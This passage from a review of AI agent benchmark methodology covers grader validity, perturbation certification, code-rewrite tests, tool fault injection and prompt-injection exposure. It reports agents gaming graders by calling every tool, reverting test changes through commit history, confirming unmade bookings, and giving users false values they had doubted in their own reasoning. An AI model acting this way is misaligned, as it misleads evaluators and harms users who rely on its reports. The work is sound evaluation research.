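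The method depends on the correct call staying unique after the perturbation. One group of edits gives the correct tool a misleading description, or changes the advertised speed or cost of competing tools. These edits cut accuracy by roughly 40%, while typos and paraphrases cut it by less than 5%. An agent misled by a description may have chosen sensibly from what it could see, but it is still graded against the original call. Part of the 40% drop may therefore come from the grader. Checking whether the tools the agents chose could have done the job would show how much.

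Agent Security Bench, another benchmark for prompt injection, has a weaker grader. Its tools return fixed responses whatever their arguments, so the grader only checks whether the agent called every tool on a list. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B earned a perfect score by calling all the available tools at every step. The grader also ignores order, so an agent can pass even if it makes a payment before checking the balance.

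A state-based grader would catch an agent that calls every tool if the unnecessary calls changed something. But it couldn't detect whether an agent checked the balance first, because reading doesn't change the database. If the order matters, the builder also needs to check the agent's actions. Kadu and colleagues log whether the agent reopened the page with the original information but don't score it, because an agent that sees the current value elsewhere can succeed without reopening the page.

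### How EnvOS certifies a changing environment

*EnvOS* tests agents that operate software while its records change. In the clinic task, the agent uses mail, a calendar and a booking portal to book a suitable appointment. The portal first shows the agent the location of a clinic session. On the agent's next booking request, the application changes the stored location without notice. The original page stays available to the agent, but the agent passes only if its booking is correct under the new record.

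Kadu and colleagues write a perturbation as ρ = (δ, τ, c, g), where δ is the change to the database, τ is the event that triggers it, c is the channel through which the agent can learn about it, and g is a guard that prevents it from happening twice. Keeping δ and c separate matters because neither a change to the record nor a notice to the agent proves that the other happened. The application updates the record before it generates any notice.

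In the project's exploratory environments, which simulate a clinic, a hotel and a travel desk, a manifest binds the task, the application's state, the state change, the observation channel, the checker and the reward. Certification consists of 389 automated assertions in four layers:

- The world layer confirms that the intended record changes once, that nothing else changes, and that the starting state is clean.
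- The observation layer confirms that every channel reports the same facts about the change.
- The recovery layer runs two scripted agents, one competent and one with a deliberate weakness.
- The checker layer tests each failure label on a genuine example and on a near miss that should not receive it.

The recovery layer admits a case only if

R(π\* | E) = 1, R(π\* | Eρ) = 1, R(π⁻ | E) = 1, R(π⁻ | Eρ) < 1.

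The competent script π\* is a reference solution, so it must succeed in both the clean environment E and the perturbed environment Eρ. The weak script π⁻ must succeed in E and fail in Eρ, so its failure comes from the change and not from general incompetence. R is the share of five success conditions that a run meets.

In the insurance task, the weak script can expose cases that don't test what their builder intended. If the limit falls from $1,000 to $850 and the claim after the deductible is $800, the right amount is $800 either way, so an agent that uses the outdated limit still passes. Kadu and colleagues therefore run such scripts on every generated case, not just on the template.

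In the exploratory environments, they found five cases in which the weak script succeeded even after the change. They also found six errors in which checkers rejected correct behavior because they looked for literal strings, so they revised the checkers and regraded the stored runs. In 11 early clinic runs, a mail service carried messages over from one run to the next. They excluded the worst-affected variant from the main analysis and added a check that runs start from a clean state.

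Certification also stopped some experiments before any model ran. In one, the three conditions failed 8, 9 and 18 checks. Certification stopped a screenshot-only version because content did not fit the screen in 18 of 144 page checks and 4 of 404 values were illegible.

While developing the clinic experiments, Kadu and colleagues recorded 11 defects, seven of which had already affected runs scored as a model's success or failure. In 3 of 12 runs the perturbation never happened, and in another case the scorer counted a message about the provider's usage limit as the agent's failure. They now check whether a run was valid before deciding whether the agent succeeded.

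In the certified tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 clinic cases when the final page showed nothing extra, in 2 when it showed a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 when it showed the current location. A broken grader is unlikely to explain the score of zero, which would normally suggest a broken test. A scripted agent had solved every case, and the same grader passed 15 runs once Claude could see the new location. Claude had not been told that the location had changed, which affects how much blame it deserves but not whether the booking was correct.

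### Control runs on a small database

A builder can test a grader in a similar way without the rest of *EnvOS*. On each perturbed case, the grader must pass the reference solution and a different correct solution, and it must fail a run that does nothing and a plausible wrong solution. Short scripts can run all four checks.

Suppose Ana asks to move her 3 March flight to the morning departure on 5 March, and the perturbed database contains these reservations:

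| Reservation | Passenger | Flight | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Ana | 101 | 3 March | Active |
| R2 | Ben | 122 | 5 March | Active |
| R3 | Cara | 305 | 5 March | Active |

The perturbation added Cara's reservation and renumbered the morning flight on 5 March from 118 to 140. Flight 122 leaves that evening. The evaluator accepts either a direct change to R1 or a cancellation followed by a new booking.

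The builder scripts five runs. One uses a reference solution with the new flight number to move R1 to flight 140, and one does nothing. Two make plausible mistakes: one moves Ana to the evening flight, and the other books flight 140 without cancelling R1. The last cancels R1 and books flight 140. The table shows how five possible graders would mark each run.

| Grader | Move R1 to 140 | Do nothing | Evening flight | Book 140, keep R1 | Cancel R1, book 140 |
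|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdict** | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Saved end state from the clean case | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Replay of the old solution | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Replay of the corrected solution | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ana has an active seat on flight 140 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| That is her only active reservation, and nobody else's has changed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

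The saved end state lacks Cara's reservation and has the old flight number, so no run can match it. A builder who tested the grader only on the three bad runs would miss this, because the grader rejects every run, including those three.

Replaying the old solution on the perturbed database is worse. Flight 118 no longer exists, so the replay fails and only the run that does nothing passes, as with the broken rebooking tool.

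Correcting the flight number fixes both problems, but the grader still rejects the cancellation route. A grader that checks only for an active seat on flight 140 accepts that route but also passes the double booking. The final grader grades all five runs correctly, but only because the builder thought of the double booking.

An idle run can expose false successes in real benchmarks. After their experiment, Shahriyar and colleagues checked their AgentDojo tasks for any that succeed when the agent does nothing. Every model had appeared to complete at least two of the 12 clean banking tasks, but once those that pass without any action were excluded, Mistral had no successes left. When the right outcome leaves the database unchanged, as with a question about a baggage allowance, the grader also has to check the agent's answer.

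Partial credit can reward an agent for doing nothing. In the clinic task, the five conditions are the correct booking, a single submission, no side effects, the required follow-up, and a final report that matches the record. An idle agent causes no side effects, so averaging the conditions could give it a fifth of the credit. Kadu and colleagues count a run as successful only if it meets every applicable condition, and use the average for diagnosis.

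A builder can write one wrong solution for each condition the grader checks, breaking that condition and, as far as possible, no others. Kadu and colleagues did something similar with altered copies of a finished run. One copy contained a second active booking, and another moved a bystander's appointment. A third, which the grader had to accept, changed only the capitalization and spacing of the final report.

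Control runs test only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Kadu and colleagues first tested the checker on nine corrupted records, and it rejected all of them. They later gave another AI agent the rules and some stored runs, and had it design its own corruptions. The full pipeline caught 25 of 39, counted 12 as clean, and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 valid records. They dispute 19 of the expected verdicts, so the true error rate is uncertain, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to have someone other than the grader's author write some of the controls.

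Checking a grader after the fact also requires the right records. Kadu and colleagues wrote a second scorer that shares no code with the first and ran it on 78 stored runs from earlier experiments. It confirmed all 32 failures, since one broken condition is enough to confirm a failure. It could not fully confirm any of the 46 successes, because that takes evidence for every condition. A correct booking had to use the nearest available slot, and the stored runs didn't show which slots were free at the time.

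## Rewriting a code repository without changing its behaviour

Deciding whether a reworded request still means the same thing takes judgement. Code allows a stronger check, because a researcher can run the old and new programs on the same input and compare the results. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a bug report and a repository, the full set of files in a software project. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. To perturb the task, researchers rewrite the repository but leave the bug in place.

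### Running both versions

A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite that changes a program's text without changing its behavior. If P is the original program and P′ is the rewritten one, the requirement is

P′(i) = P(i) for every input i.

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same, and nobody can try every input. Differential testing instead runs both programs on a sample of inputs and compares the results. If the programs are deterministic, any difference proves that the rewrite changed the behaviour. Matching results show only that the programs agree on the inputs tried. For a repository, these inputs usually come from the project's own tests, which the researcher runs before and after the rewrite.

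The check is necessary because many rewrites that sound harmless change what the code does. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) inspected up to 20 rewritten functions for each of 39 transformations that four publications had presented as semantics-preserving. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's behaviour.

Tests can miss changes in a program's behaviour. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six language models simplify or speed up short Python programs. They compared each rewrite with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the rewrites gave a different output on at least one input. Of these 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (22%) had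 passed every test that came with the benchmark. If every rewrite with no detected fault also passed its tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were faulty.

These small programs had an average of 3 to 21 tests each. Large projects have many more, so the 7% doesn't apply to them. Fuzzing a whole project is also much harder than fuzzing a function, because someone has to define what counts as a valid input. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a public tool for comparing programs without existing tests, automates some of the set-up that earlier studies did by hand.

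### Fourteen transformations, each tested alone

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 transformations for Python repositories. Nine of them rewrite existing code, for example by swapping the branches of an "if" statement and negating its condition, or by renaming a local variable. The other five insert code that has no effect, such as a block that never runs.

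Safe rules are hard to write for a whole repository. Swapping a + b to b + a is harmless for numbers but not for text, and Python code usually doesn't state which of the two a variable holds. The tool tries to infer the types and leaves the sum alone if it can't. Adding an unused variable is harmless unless the function calls `locals()`, which returns all the function's local variables. A single rewritten repository contains thousands of changes, so even a rule that rarely fails will probably change the code's behaviour somewhere.

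Mahmud and colleagues tested each transformation on its own in three projects, which have 12,994, 10,060 and 19,917 tests. Every test kept its outcome across about 600,000 comparisons, which is strong evidence that none of the rules contains a common error.

Rare errors could remain. One rule changes `a < b` to `b > a`. If a program compares two successive lines of a file with `next(lines) < next(lines)`, the rule would change this to `next(lines) > next(lines)`. Each call to `next` moves on by one line, so the changed comparison gives the opposite answer unless the lines are equal. Mahmud and colleagues exclude chained comparisons such as `a < b < c` from this rule but don't mention operands that are function calls. Such code may not occur in the three projects, or no test may reach it.

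### Combining the transformations

Each perturbed repository in the experiments uses three of the 14 transformations, applied at randomly chosen places. Mahmud and colleagues argue that the combination preserves behaviour because each transformation does. If T₁ and T₂ both preserve the behaviour of every program, then T₂(T₁(P)) behaves like T₁(P), which behaves like P.

The logic is sound, but the tests support only the weaker premise that each transformation preserved the tested behavior of three projects. In a combination, T₂ works on T₁'s output, which may contain patterns absent from those projects. For example, one rule could rename a variable from "following" to "next" without causing any problem by itself, while another turns "for" loops into "while" loops that call Python's built-in function `next`. If both rules change the same function, the loop will try to call the variable and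 crash. The loop rule of Mahmud and colleagues checks for this clash and skips the loop, so the example would not occur in their repositories. But testing either rule alone might never show whether such a check works.

Mahmud and colleagues did not rerun the tests on each perturbed repository before giving it to an agent. This check would have been fairly easy to add, since the grader already runs tests at the end of every agent run.

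The omission matters because the drops they measured are small. They ran four models in two harnesses on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software issues, for a total of 16 configurations. The success rate fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 6. Averaged over the four models, the drop ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 points, depending on the harness and the benchmark. If an agent solved 80% of valid perturbed cases and 2% of all perturbed cases were broken, the broken cases alone would add 1.6 points to the measured drop.

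The results give some reassurance that the transformations don't regularly break a task. One that did would lower every agent's score on that task, but no task got worse in all eight combinations of model and harness. This comparison would miss an error that affected only an occasional repository. Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop, so rerunning the tests on the perturbed versions of those three would be a good first check.

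The design of the experiment makes individual broken cases hard to spot. For each task, Mahmud and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on the clean repository and once on each of 20 perturbed versions. They show that, with R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν)/R,

where σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν is the average noise from running the same version again. The variance is smallest when K = 1, so one run per version gives the most precise average. But a single failure cannot show whether the version was broken or the agent was unlucky.

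They chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, but they measured the clean rate in 20 fresh runs, so this selection does not create a false drop.

### Decoys and agents that undo the changes

A rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour can still change things that programmers rely on. Two of the 14 transformations add decoys, either unused text that resembles something an agent might search for or a method with a plausible name that does nothing. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the bug report and was misled by several planted strings containing it. The task can still be solved, and careful reading exposes the decoys, but they would slow human programmers down too. A drop in performance caused by decoys therefore measures resistance to misleading code, which is a different ability from coping with ordinary changes of style.

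In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed their test to create this extra work. They route imports through chains of four intermediate files, move constants into separate data files, and place near-copies of the file that needs fixing beside the real one. They used the benchmark's tests to check that behaviour was unchanged. The average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The 17-point drop therefore reflects both the added difficulty and any weakness in handling unfamiliar code.

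Some agents undid the perturbation. While working on the browser project qutebrowser, MiniMax M2.5 searched the commit history, the record of saved changes to a repository. It found the transformations in the latest commit and reverted them before fixing the bug. Mahmud and colleagues had to limit the number of planted keywords and changed files because agents otherwise often noticed the changes and reset the repository. An agent that resets the repository is tested on the clean task, which makes the measured drop too small. How often this happened in the final experiment is unknown, since Mahmud and colleagues read only 20 runs and picked most of them because something unusual had happened or seemed likely.

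Other failures were clearly due to the agent's own mistakes. In a run on the testing tool pytest, Kimi K2.5 attributed a test failure to a text string that a transformation had split in two, and submitted an incorrect patch without investigating further.

### A saved patch that no longer applies

Rerunning the tests can show that a rewrite left working code intact and the bug in place, but not that a correct fix would still pass. The obvious way to check that is to apply the reference solution, which for a coding task is a saved patch. A patch lists the lines to remove and add, with a few neighboring lines that show where they belong.

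In this invented function, a full flight should have 0 seats left, but the code returns 1:

```python
def seats_left(flight):
    if flight.booked < flight.capacity:
        return flight.capacity - flight.booked
    else:
        return 1
```

The saved patch replaces the last line:

```diff
     if flight.booked < flight.capacity:
         return flight.capacity - flight.booked
     else:
-        return 1
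+        return 0
```

A transformation then swaps the two branches:

```python
def seats_left(flight):
    if not (flight.booked < flight.capacity):
        return 1
    else:
        return flight.capacity - flight.booked
```

The new function returns the same value as the old one for every flight, including the wrong value for full flights. But the patch fails to apply because it needs a `return 1` directly below `else:`, and no such line exists. An agent can still fix the bug by changing 1 to 0 in its new place. As with the replay of saved tool calls, the failure shows only that the saved solution no longer fits the code.

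A builder can produce a patch that fits the transformed buggy repository by applying the same transformation, with the same random choices, to the fixed repository and comparing the two. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, uses this idea for the grader's tests, which also arrive as a patch. His tool renames about 900 identifiers (names of classes, methods and variables) in each Java task, so tests that use the old names would not compile. The tool first renames everything in the original repository and saves each new name. It then adds the tests to a fresh copy, repeats the renaming with the saved names, and takes the difference between the two results as the new test patch. Drăgoi excluded 82 of 1,960 runs because the evaluation did not finish, for example because of a conflict while applying the test patch.

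With a fitted reference patch, a builder can make three checks on each rewritten repository before any agent sees it.

| Tests to run | Code to run them on | Required result | Error that the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed before | Rewritten, bug still present | Pass | The rewrite broke working code |
| Tests that expose the bug | Rewritten, bug still present | Fail | The rewrite repaired the bug |
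| All of these tests | Rewritten, with the fitted patch | Pass | The rewrite prevents a correct fix from passing |

Drăgoi found no significant drop in success score for either Claude Code or Codex on 25 tasks with 10 runs per version. The average change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.6. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the score is the share of a task's tests that pass. Most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, so an agent that left the bug in place and broke nothing else could still score well.

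### Mapping the agent's work back to the original

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) change each task at four levels without having to rewrite the grader's tests. They change the wording of the bug report, the names in the repository, the order of definitions within files, and the code near the bug.

To change the names the agent sees, Chen and colleagues leave the real files alone and put a translator between the agent and the repository. A class called `QuerySet` might appear to the agent as `LedgerSuite`. When the agent sends a command that mentions `LedgerSuite`, the translator restores the real name before the command runs. The tests can therefore keep using the original names. The translator handles command-line work, and they note that agents with other tools, such as a code editor's, may need adaptations.

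The other two changes to the code alter real files. Chen and colleagues keep a rewritten repository only if the tests that passed before still pass and the tests that expose the bug still fail. These are the first two checks in the table. People also inspected 100 random cases at each level and confirmed that the cases still described the same task.

At the end of a run, the program ignores any patch text that the agent wrote and looks at the files themselves. If b_f is the original content of file f and r′_f is its final content, the submission consists of

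Diff(b_f, r′_f) for every file f whose content changed.

The program computes these differences against the original files, so the patch always fits the original repository. It contains the researchers' reordering and rewriting as well as the agent's fix. If a rewrite had broken something, the failure would be counted against the agent, so the result is only as trustworthy as the earlier checks. The risk is greatest for the code near the bug, because a language model rewrites it and the new version is kept or discarded based on test results. Dristi and Dwyer found that tests miss some errors in this kind of rewrite. Neither of the two test conditions shows that a correct fix would pass.

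With all four changes, success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Changing only the names lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the three models that Chen and colleagues tested this way, more than any other single change. They attribute much of the drop to models having seen these public repositories during training. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes, but took 8% more actions on the changed versions.

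This result suggests that the changes did not make the tasks much harder to solve. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion of them as it did on SWE-bench Verified, it would have lost about five, and random variation could hide a loss that small. If the explanation is right, part of the drop occurred because memory had inflated the clean score, and the agent is no worse at handling unfamiliar code than its perturbed score indicates.

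### Rewriting the code around a bug

In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can prove that a bug exists by writing a test that exposes it. They begin with a working Java project and have a coding agent plant a bug in code that an existing test runs. They keep the bug only if the test passes on the original project and exposes the bug in the altered one. They then remove the test's contents, so the agent being evaluated has to write its own test.

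To vary the cases, a language model rewrites the code around the bug up to ten times, for example by splitting a function or passing a value through an extra object. After each rewrite, the program rebuilds the project, reruns the same test, and keeps the rewrite only if the test still exposes the bug. About 63% of candidates passed the whole construction process, which produced 1,300 cases. The saved test also proves that each case is solvable, because it exposes the bug.

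This condition is weaker than preserving the program's behavior, because it covers only one test. One of the ten kinds of rewrite restricts the bug to rare inputs. In the flight example, it might make the function return 1 only for full flights with more than 300 seats. A saved test that uses a 350-seat flight would still fail, but an agent's test with a 100-seat flight would now pass and miss the bug. The task is still fair, since the agent can find the condition by reading the code, but fewer tests will solve it.

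Agents succeeded less often as the number of rewrites rose. When agents also received a list of the functions that run on the way to the bug, Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 80% of cases with one rewrite and 59% with ten. Qi and colleagues use the number of rewrites to control difficulty, so this drop shouldn't count as a measure of sensitivity to coding style.

A failing test also doesn't prove that the original bug caused the failure, because a rewrite could introduce a second error that makes the same test fail. A builder could rule this out by removing the planted bug from the rewritten code and checking that the test then passes, though the bug is harder to remove once ten rewrites have spread it across several functions.

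## Injected tool faults and what the agent could have known

An agent can find a planted bug by reading the code, but it may be unable to detect a false response from a tool. If an airline's rebooking tool returns "success" but changes nothing, the agent can find out only if another tool shows the stored reservation and the agent calls it. If the agent tells the passenger the flight has been changed, it is wrong whether or not it could have checked. Whether that error reveals a weakness in the agent depends on what it had seen by then and what it could have seen.

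Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail or return false information during a run. Some faults are obvious because the tool returns an error message, while others are silent because the response looks normal. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent configurations on ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types. When a tool timed out, returned an error, refused permission or changed a field name, the configurations handled an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios correctly. When it returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the average was 4.2 to 5.2.

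In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of 1.43 billion. The tool's response includes the year, so an attentive agent can notice the problem, yet three of the five configurations presented the old figure as current. If the response left out the year, it would be hard to count the same mistake as the agent's failure.

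### Evidence that contradicts a false report

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed a protocol in *SSCBench* for separating such cases and applied it to the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Each fault gives the agent a false claim about one fact, such as "the reservation has been updated", while the stored data support a different claim. Valid counterevidence is one or more observations that together meet five conditions. The last column of the table gives invented examples for the rebooking case.

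| Condition | What it requires | Observation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A source at least as authoritative as the false report | The passenger's hunch that the change didn't go through |
| Entity | The same reservation | The passenger's other reservation |
| Scope | The state that the false report describes | A copy of the reservation from before the update |
| Independence | Information that the test has not altered to match the false report | A reservation page that the test has also falsified |
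| Sufficiency | Enough to contradict the report, given what the agent already knows about the task and tools | A failure code whose meaning the agent cannot look up |

The sufficiency condition keeps evaluators from faulting agents for ignoring an error they couldn't yet have detected. In one fault type, an order lists the wrong option for a product. The shop's product record lists the valid variants, but the agent can use it to detect the error only after seeing which variant the customer bought. Looking at the record before then doesn't count as sufficient evidence.

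Timing also matters. The first use of the affected fact is the first message, tool call or handoff after the fault whose content depends on it. Correct and cautious uses count, but a call that only looks up the fact does not. He et al. chose this broad definition so that runs without a mistake also have a first use. An agent relies on the false report if it treats the false value as true.

Let T_E be the earliest step by which the agent has received valid counterevidence, and T_S the step of first use. A run then falls into one of three conditions:

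- evidence before use: T_E < T_S;
- evidence after use: T_S < T_E < ∞;
- no evidence: T_E = ∞.

A case enters the benchmark only if the agent could have learned the truth in time. If h is the conversation up to and including the false report, there must be a continuation ρ such that

T_E(h, ρ) < T_S(h, ρ) < ∞.

The researchers have to produce and save such a continuation. It may use only the agent's normal tools and permissions, with arguments the agent could have obtained from the conversation or the tools. This resembles the feasibility condition in a task contract, except that the continuation must uncover the truth and need not finish the task. If the researchers can't find one, they treat the case as unresolved.

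### A reservation update that never happens

In He and colleagues' main example of a fault, a passenger asks to change a reservation. The agent calls the update tool, the test suppresses the change, and the tool still returns a success status. In the saved continuation, the agent reads the reservation back, using the number it already has, and sees the old flight. This meets all five conditions as long as no other update has changed the same field in the meantime.

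The same fault can lead to very different runs.

| Step | Evidence before use | Evidence after use | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent calls the tool, which returns "success" | The agent calls the tool, which returns "success" | The agent calls the tool, which returns "success" |
| 2 | It reads the unchanged reservation | It tells the passenger that the flight has changed | It tells the passenger that the flight has changed |
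| 3 | It tells the passenger that the flight has changed | It reads the unchanged reservation | The conversation ends |

Counting false statements would give the three runs the same score, even though only the agent in the first column made the claim after seeing it contradicted.

### What 1,191 faulted runs showed

He and colleagues drew up 602 candidate cases and screened them in a fixed order, without using the agents' results, until they had 30 of each fault type, or 120 in all. Three of the five model configurations ran each case up to three times, and the other two ran it once. A configuration faced a fault only if it had first solved the clean case. This produced 1,191 faulted runs. Reviewers labelled a sample of 120 of these runs to check the automatic timing.

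The main results use one run per case and configuration. The table leaves out five runs in which the agent never used the affected fact.

| False information | Runs | Evidence before use | Evidence after use | No evidence | Relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved to before the outbound flight | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong category of payment method | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
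| Wrong option for an ordered item | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Update reported but not made | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

For the item options, the last column excludes control cases and runs in which reliance was unclear.

With the return dates, the tool response contradicted itself by giving a return date before the departure date, yet every agent relied on the false date. This is a real failure, but the protocol requires only that agents have sufficient evidence, and such evidence can be hard to notice. The payment records also contradicted themselves, because the false category conflicted with an identifier that the test had left intact, and agents relied on that category in 59% of runs.

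The suppressed updates gave the most varied results. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen contrary evidence in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it later in 27, and never saw it in 57. The published figures also imply that agents saw contrary evidence in time in 57 of the 141 runs, and avoided the error in 40 of them. In the 84 runs without timely evidence, they always relied on the report.

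In the same runs, the ranking of configurations depends on the question. The last column can be calculated from the published percentages to within one run.

| Configuration | Runs | Evidence before use | Evidence after use | No evidence | Relied on the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
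| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek Flash on overall reliance. But V4 Pro never saw any contrary evidence, so its 30 errors don't show whether it would have ignored it. Flash usually checked, but still repeated the false claim in about half of the runs where it did. Flash accounted for 13 or 14 of the 17 runs in which an agent disregarded evidence, so the pooled figure mostly describes Flash.

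These comparisons do not establish causation, because the agents decided whether to check, and an agent inclined to check may also be better at interpreting what it finds. Two paired experiments are more informative. For two configurations, He and colleagues made the stored record agree with the false report, so checking could not reveal the truth. Reliance on the false report rose from 47 of the 56 pairs to all 56, so the contradiction in the record had prevented nine errors.

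The other experiment removed an interface cue that led agents to read the reservation back. Across four configurations, the number of runs in which the agent read it back fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and the number in which it did so before using the false report fell from 54 to 0. Agents relied on the report in all 115 runs, up from 76. One of the four configurations used GPT-5.6 Luna, which the report had misled only once before but now misled every time, so its carefulness depended on how the interface presented the task.

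Repeated runs of the same case with the same configuration sometimes fell into different evidence conditions. This happened in 11 of the 89 combinations of case and configuration that had repeated usable runs. A builder therefore can't label a case once and apply that label to every run.

### Failing to check and ignoring evidence

There is a good argument for blaming an agent that never checks, because the benchmark guarantees that it could have learned the truth, and in the suppressed-update cases one call was enough. A passenger whose flight was never booked cannot board, whether the agent overlooked a contradiction or never looked for one. False tool responses also occur in practice. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified bug reports from 1,774 public tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard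 for connecting agents to tools. About 13% of the 14,829 failures they found were incorrect outputs in a valid format.

On the other side, the tool's documentation says that a success status means the change has been saved. A human clerk would normally believe it, and an agent that doubted every response would have no reason to trust the second reading either. Checking also has a cost. If p is the probability that a success report is false, L the loss from not noticing and c the cost of checking, an agent should check when

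pL > c.

Suppose one update in 10,000 silently fails. Checking an update is then worth up to 4 cents if a failure means a missed flight that costs $400, and up to a twentieth of a cent if it means losing a seat preference worth $5. A benchmark that injects a false report into every faulted run can't show whether checking is worthwhile, because it sets the failure probability p to 1 without telling the agent. An agent that read back every record would do very well on suppressed updates, but the reliance rate would not include the cost of those extra calls in ordinary use.

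The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The 101 errors in 141 runs are good evidence that these agents act on false confirmations. The claim that they disregard contrary evidence can be tested only in the 57 runs where they saw that evidence in time, and they disregarded it in 17 of those (30%). He et al. recommend reporting each claim with the number of runs that could have tested it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no runs that could test the claim about contrary evidence.

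By the end, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report in 26 of the 27 runs where evidence arrived too late to prevent the mistake, but it still endorsed the report in 14 of the 17 where evidence had arrived in time. Late evidence therefore often led to a correction, although a corrected statement doesn't show that the agent also repaired the reservation.

Warnings about tool failures help some agents a great deal. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with alternative tools, and tested agents on it with and without a prompt telling them to expect tool failures. When a tool returned plausible but false data once, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, while its success on clean tasks fell slightly, from 71.25% to 68.75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. So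 some agents can detect false data but rarely do so without a warning.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) compared paired runs on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. In one run of each pair, the tool result included a notice naming the violated property and the tools available for recovery. Across four models, the notice raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%, according to Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. Part of the gain may come from naming the recovery tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the fault. Most runs still failed with the notice, which suggests that detecting the fault was not the only difficulty.

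An agent can also have reason to doubt a tool because it already knows the answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models each question three times without a tool and counted it as known if at least two answers were right. They then corrupted the tool's response. On arithmetic with a code executor, models reported the false number for an average of 33.5% of the problems they had solved alone. In some runs, the model questioned the result in its reasoning, or even wrote the right value there, before giving the user the false one, which is strong evidence that it disregarded information it had.

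The same measure is harder to interpret for web searches, where models abandoned known answers 56.4% of the time. An agent that remembers who the German chancellor was should usually defer to a recent search, since the chancellor may have changed. He et al. avoid this difficulty by not accepting an agent's own assertions as counterevidence.

Another of Yang and colleagues' tasks contains errors that an agent probably could not have caught. The agent summarizes documents using a second language model that returns a five-sentence summary without the source text. Some of the documents are papers published after every model's knowledge cutoff. If the summary contains a plausible false claim about such a paper, nothing in the tool's output or the agent's memory contradicts it. The overall adoption rate of 40.1% for this tool therefore includes both avoidable and unavoidable errors. Models adopted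 false claims more often for the newer papers.

### Changed content that the agent never reads

All of these measures depend on the false content reaching the agent. In prompt injection tests, it often doesn't. In the AgentDojo study by Shahriyar and colleagues, the inserted text appeared in the tool messages shown to the model in only 1,089 of 2,592 hostile runs (42%). In the other 1,503, the agent took a route that avoided the text, or never got far enough to read it.

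The second explanation probably accounts for many of those runs, because the four models were small and often failed the clean tasks. They completed zero to seven of the 12 clean tasks in the office suite, depending on the model and the prompt. More capable agents would probably retrieve more of the data and see more of the inserted text, so 42% is not a general estimate of exposure in AgentDojo. In the same team's invoice experiment, the harness retrieved the first record for the agent, so the agent was certain to see the changed invoice.

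If an unexposed agent completes the task, it has shown that it can do so without reading the hostile text. That is useful to know, since an agent that opens fewer documents will encounter fewer attacks. It says nothing about whether the agent would obey the text if it read it. If E is the exposure rate and R the share of exposed runs in which the agent resists, then

attack success rate = E × (1 − R).

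An agent with E = 90% and R = 80% has an attack success rate of 18%, and so does an agent with E = 30% and R = 40%. When it reads the text, the second agent obeys three times as often as the first. If a different task led it to read the text as often as the first agent does, its attack success rate would rise to 54%.

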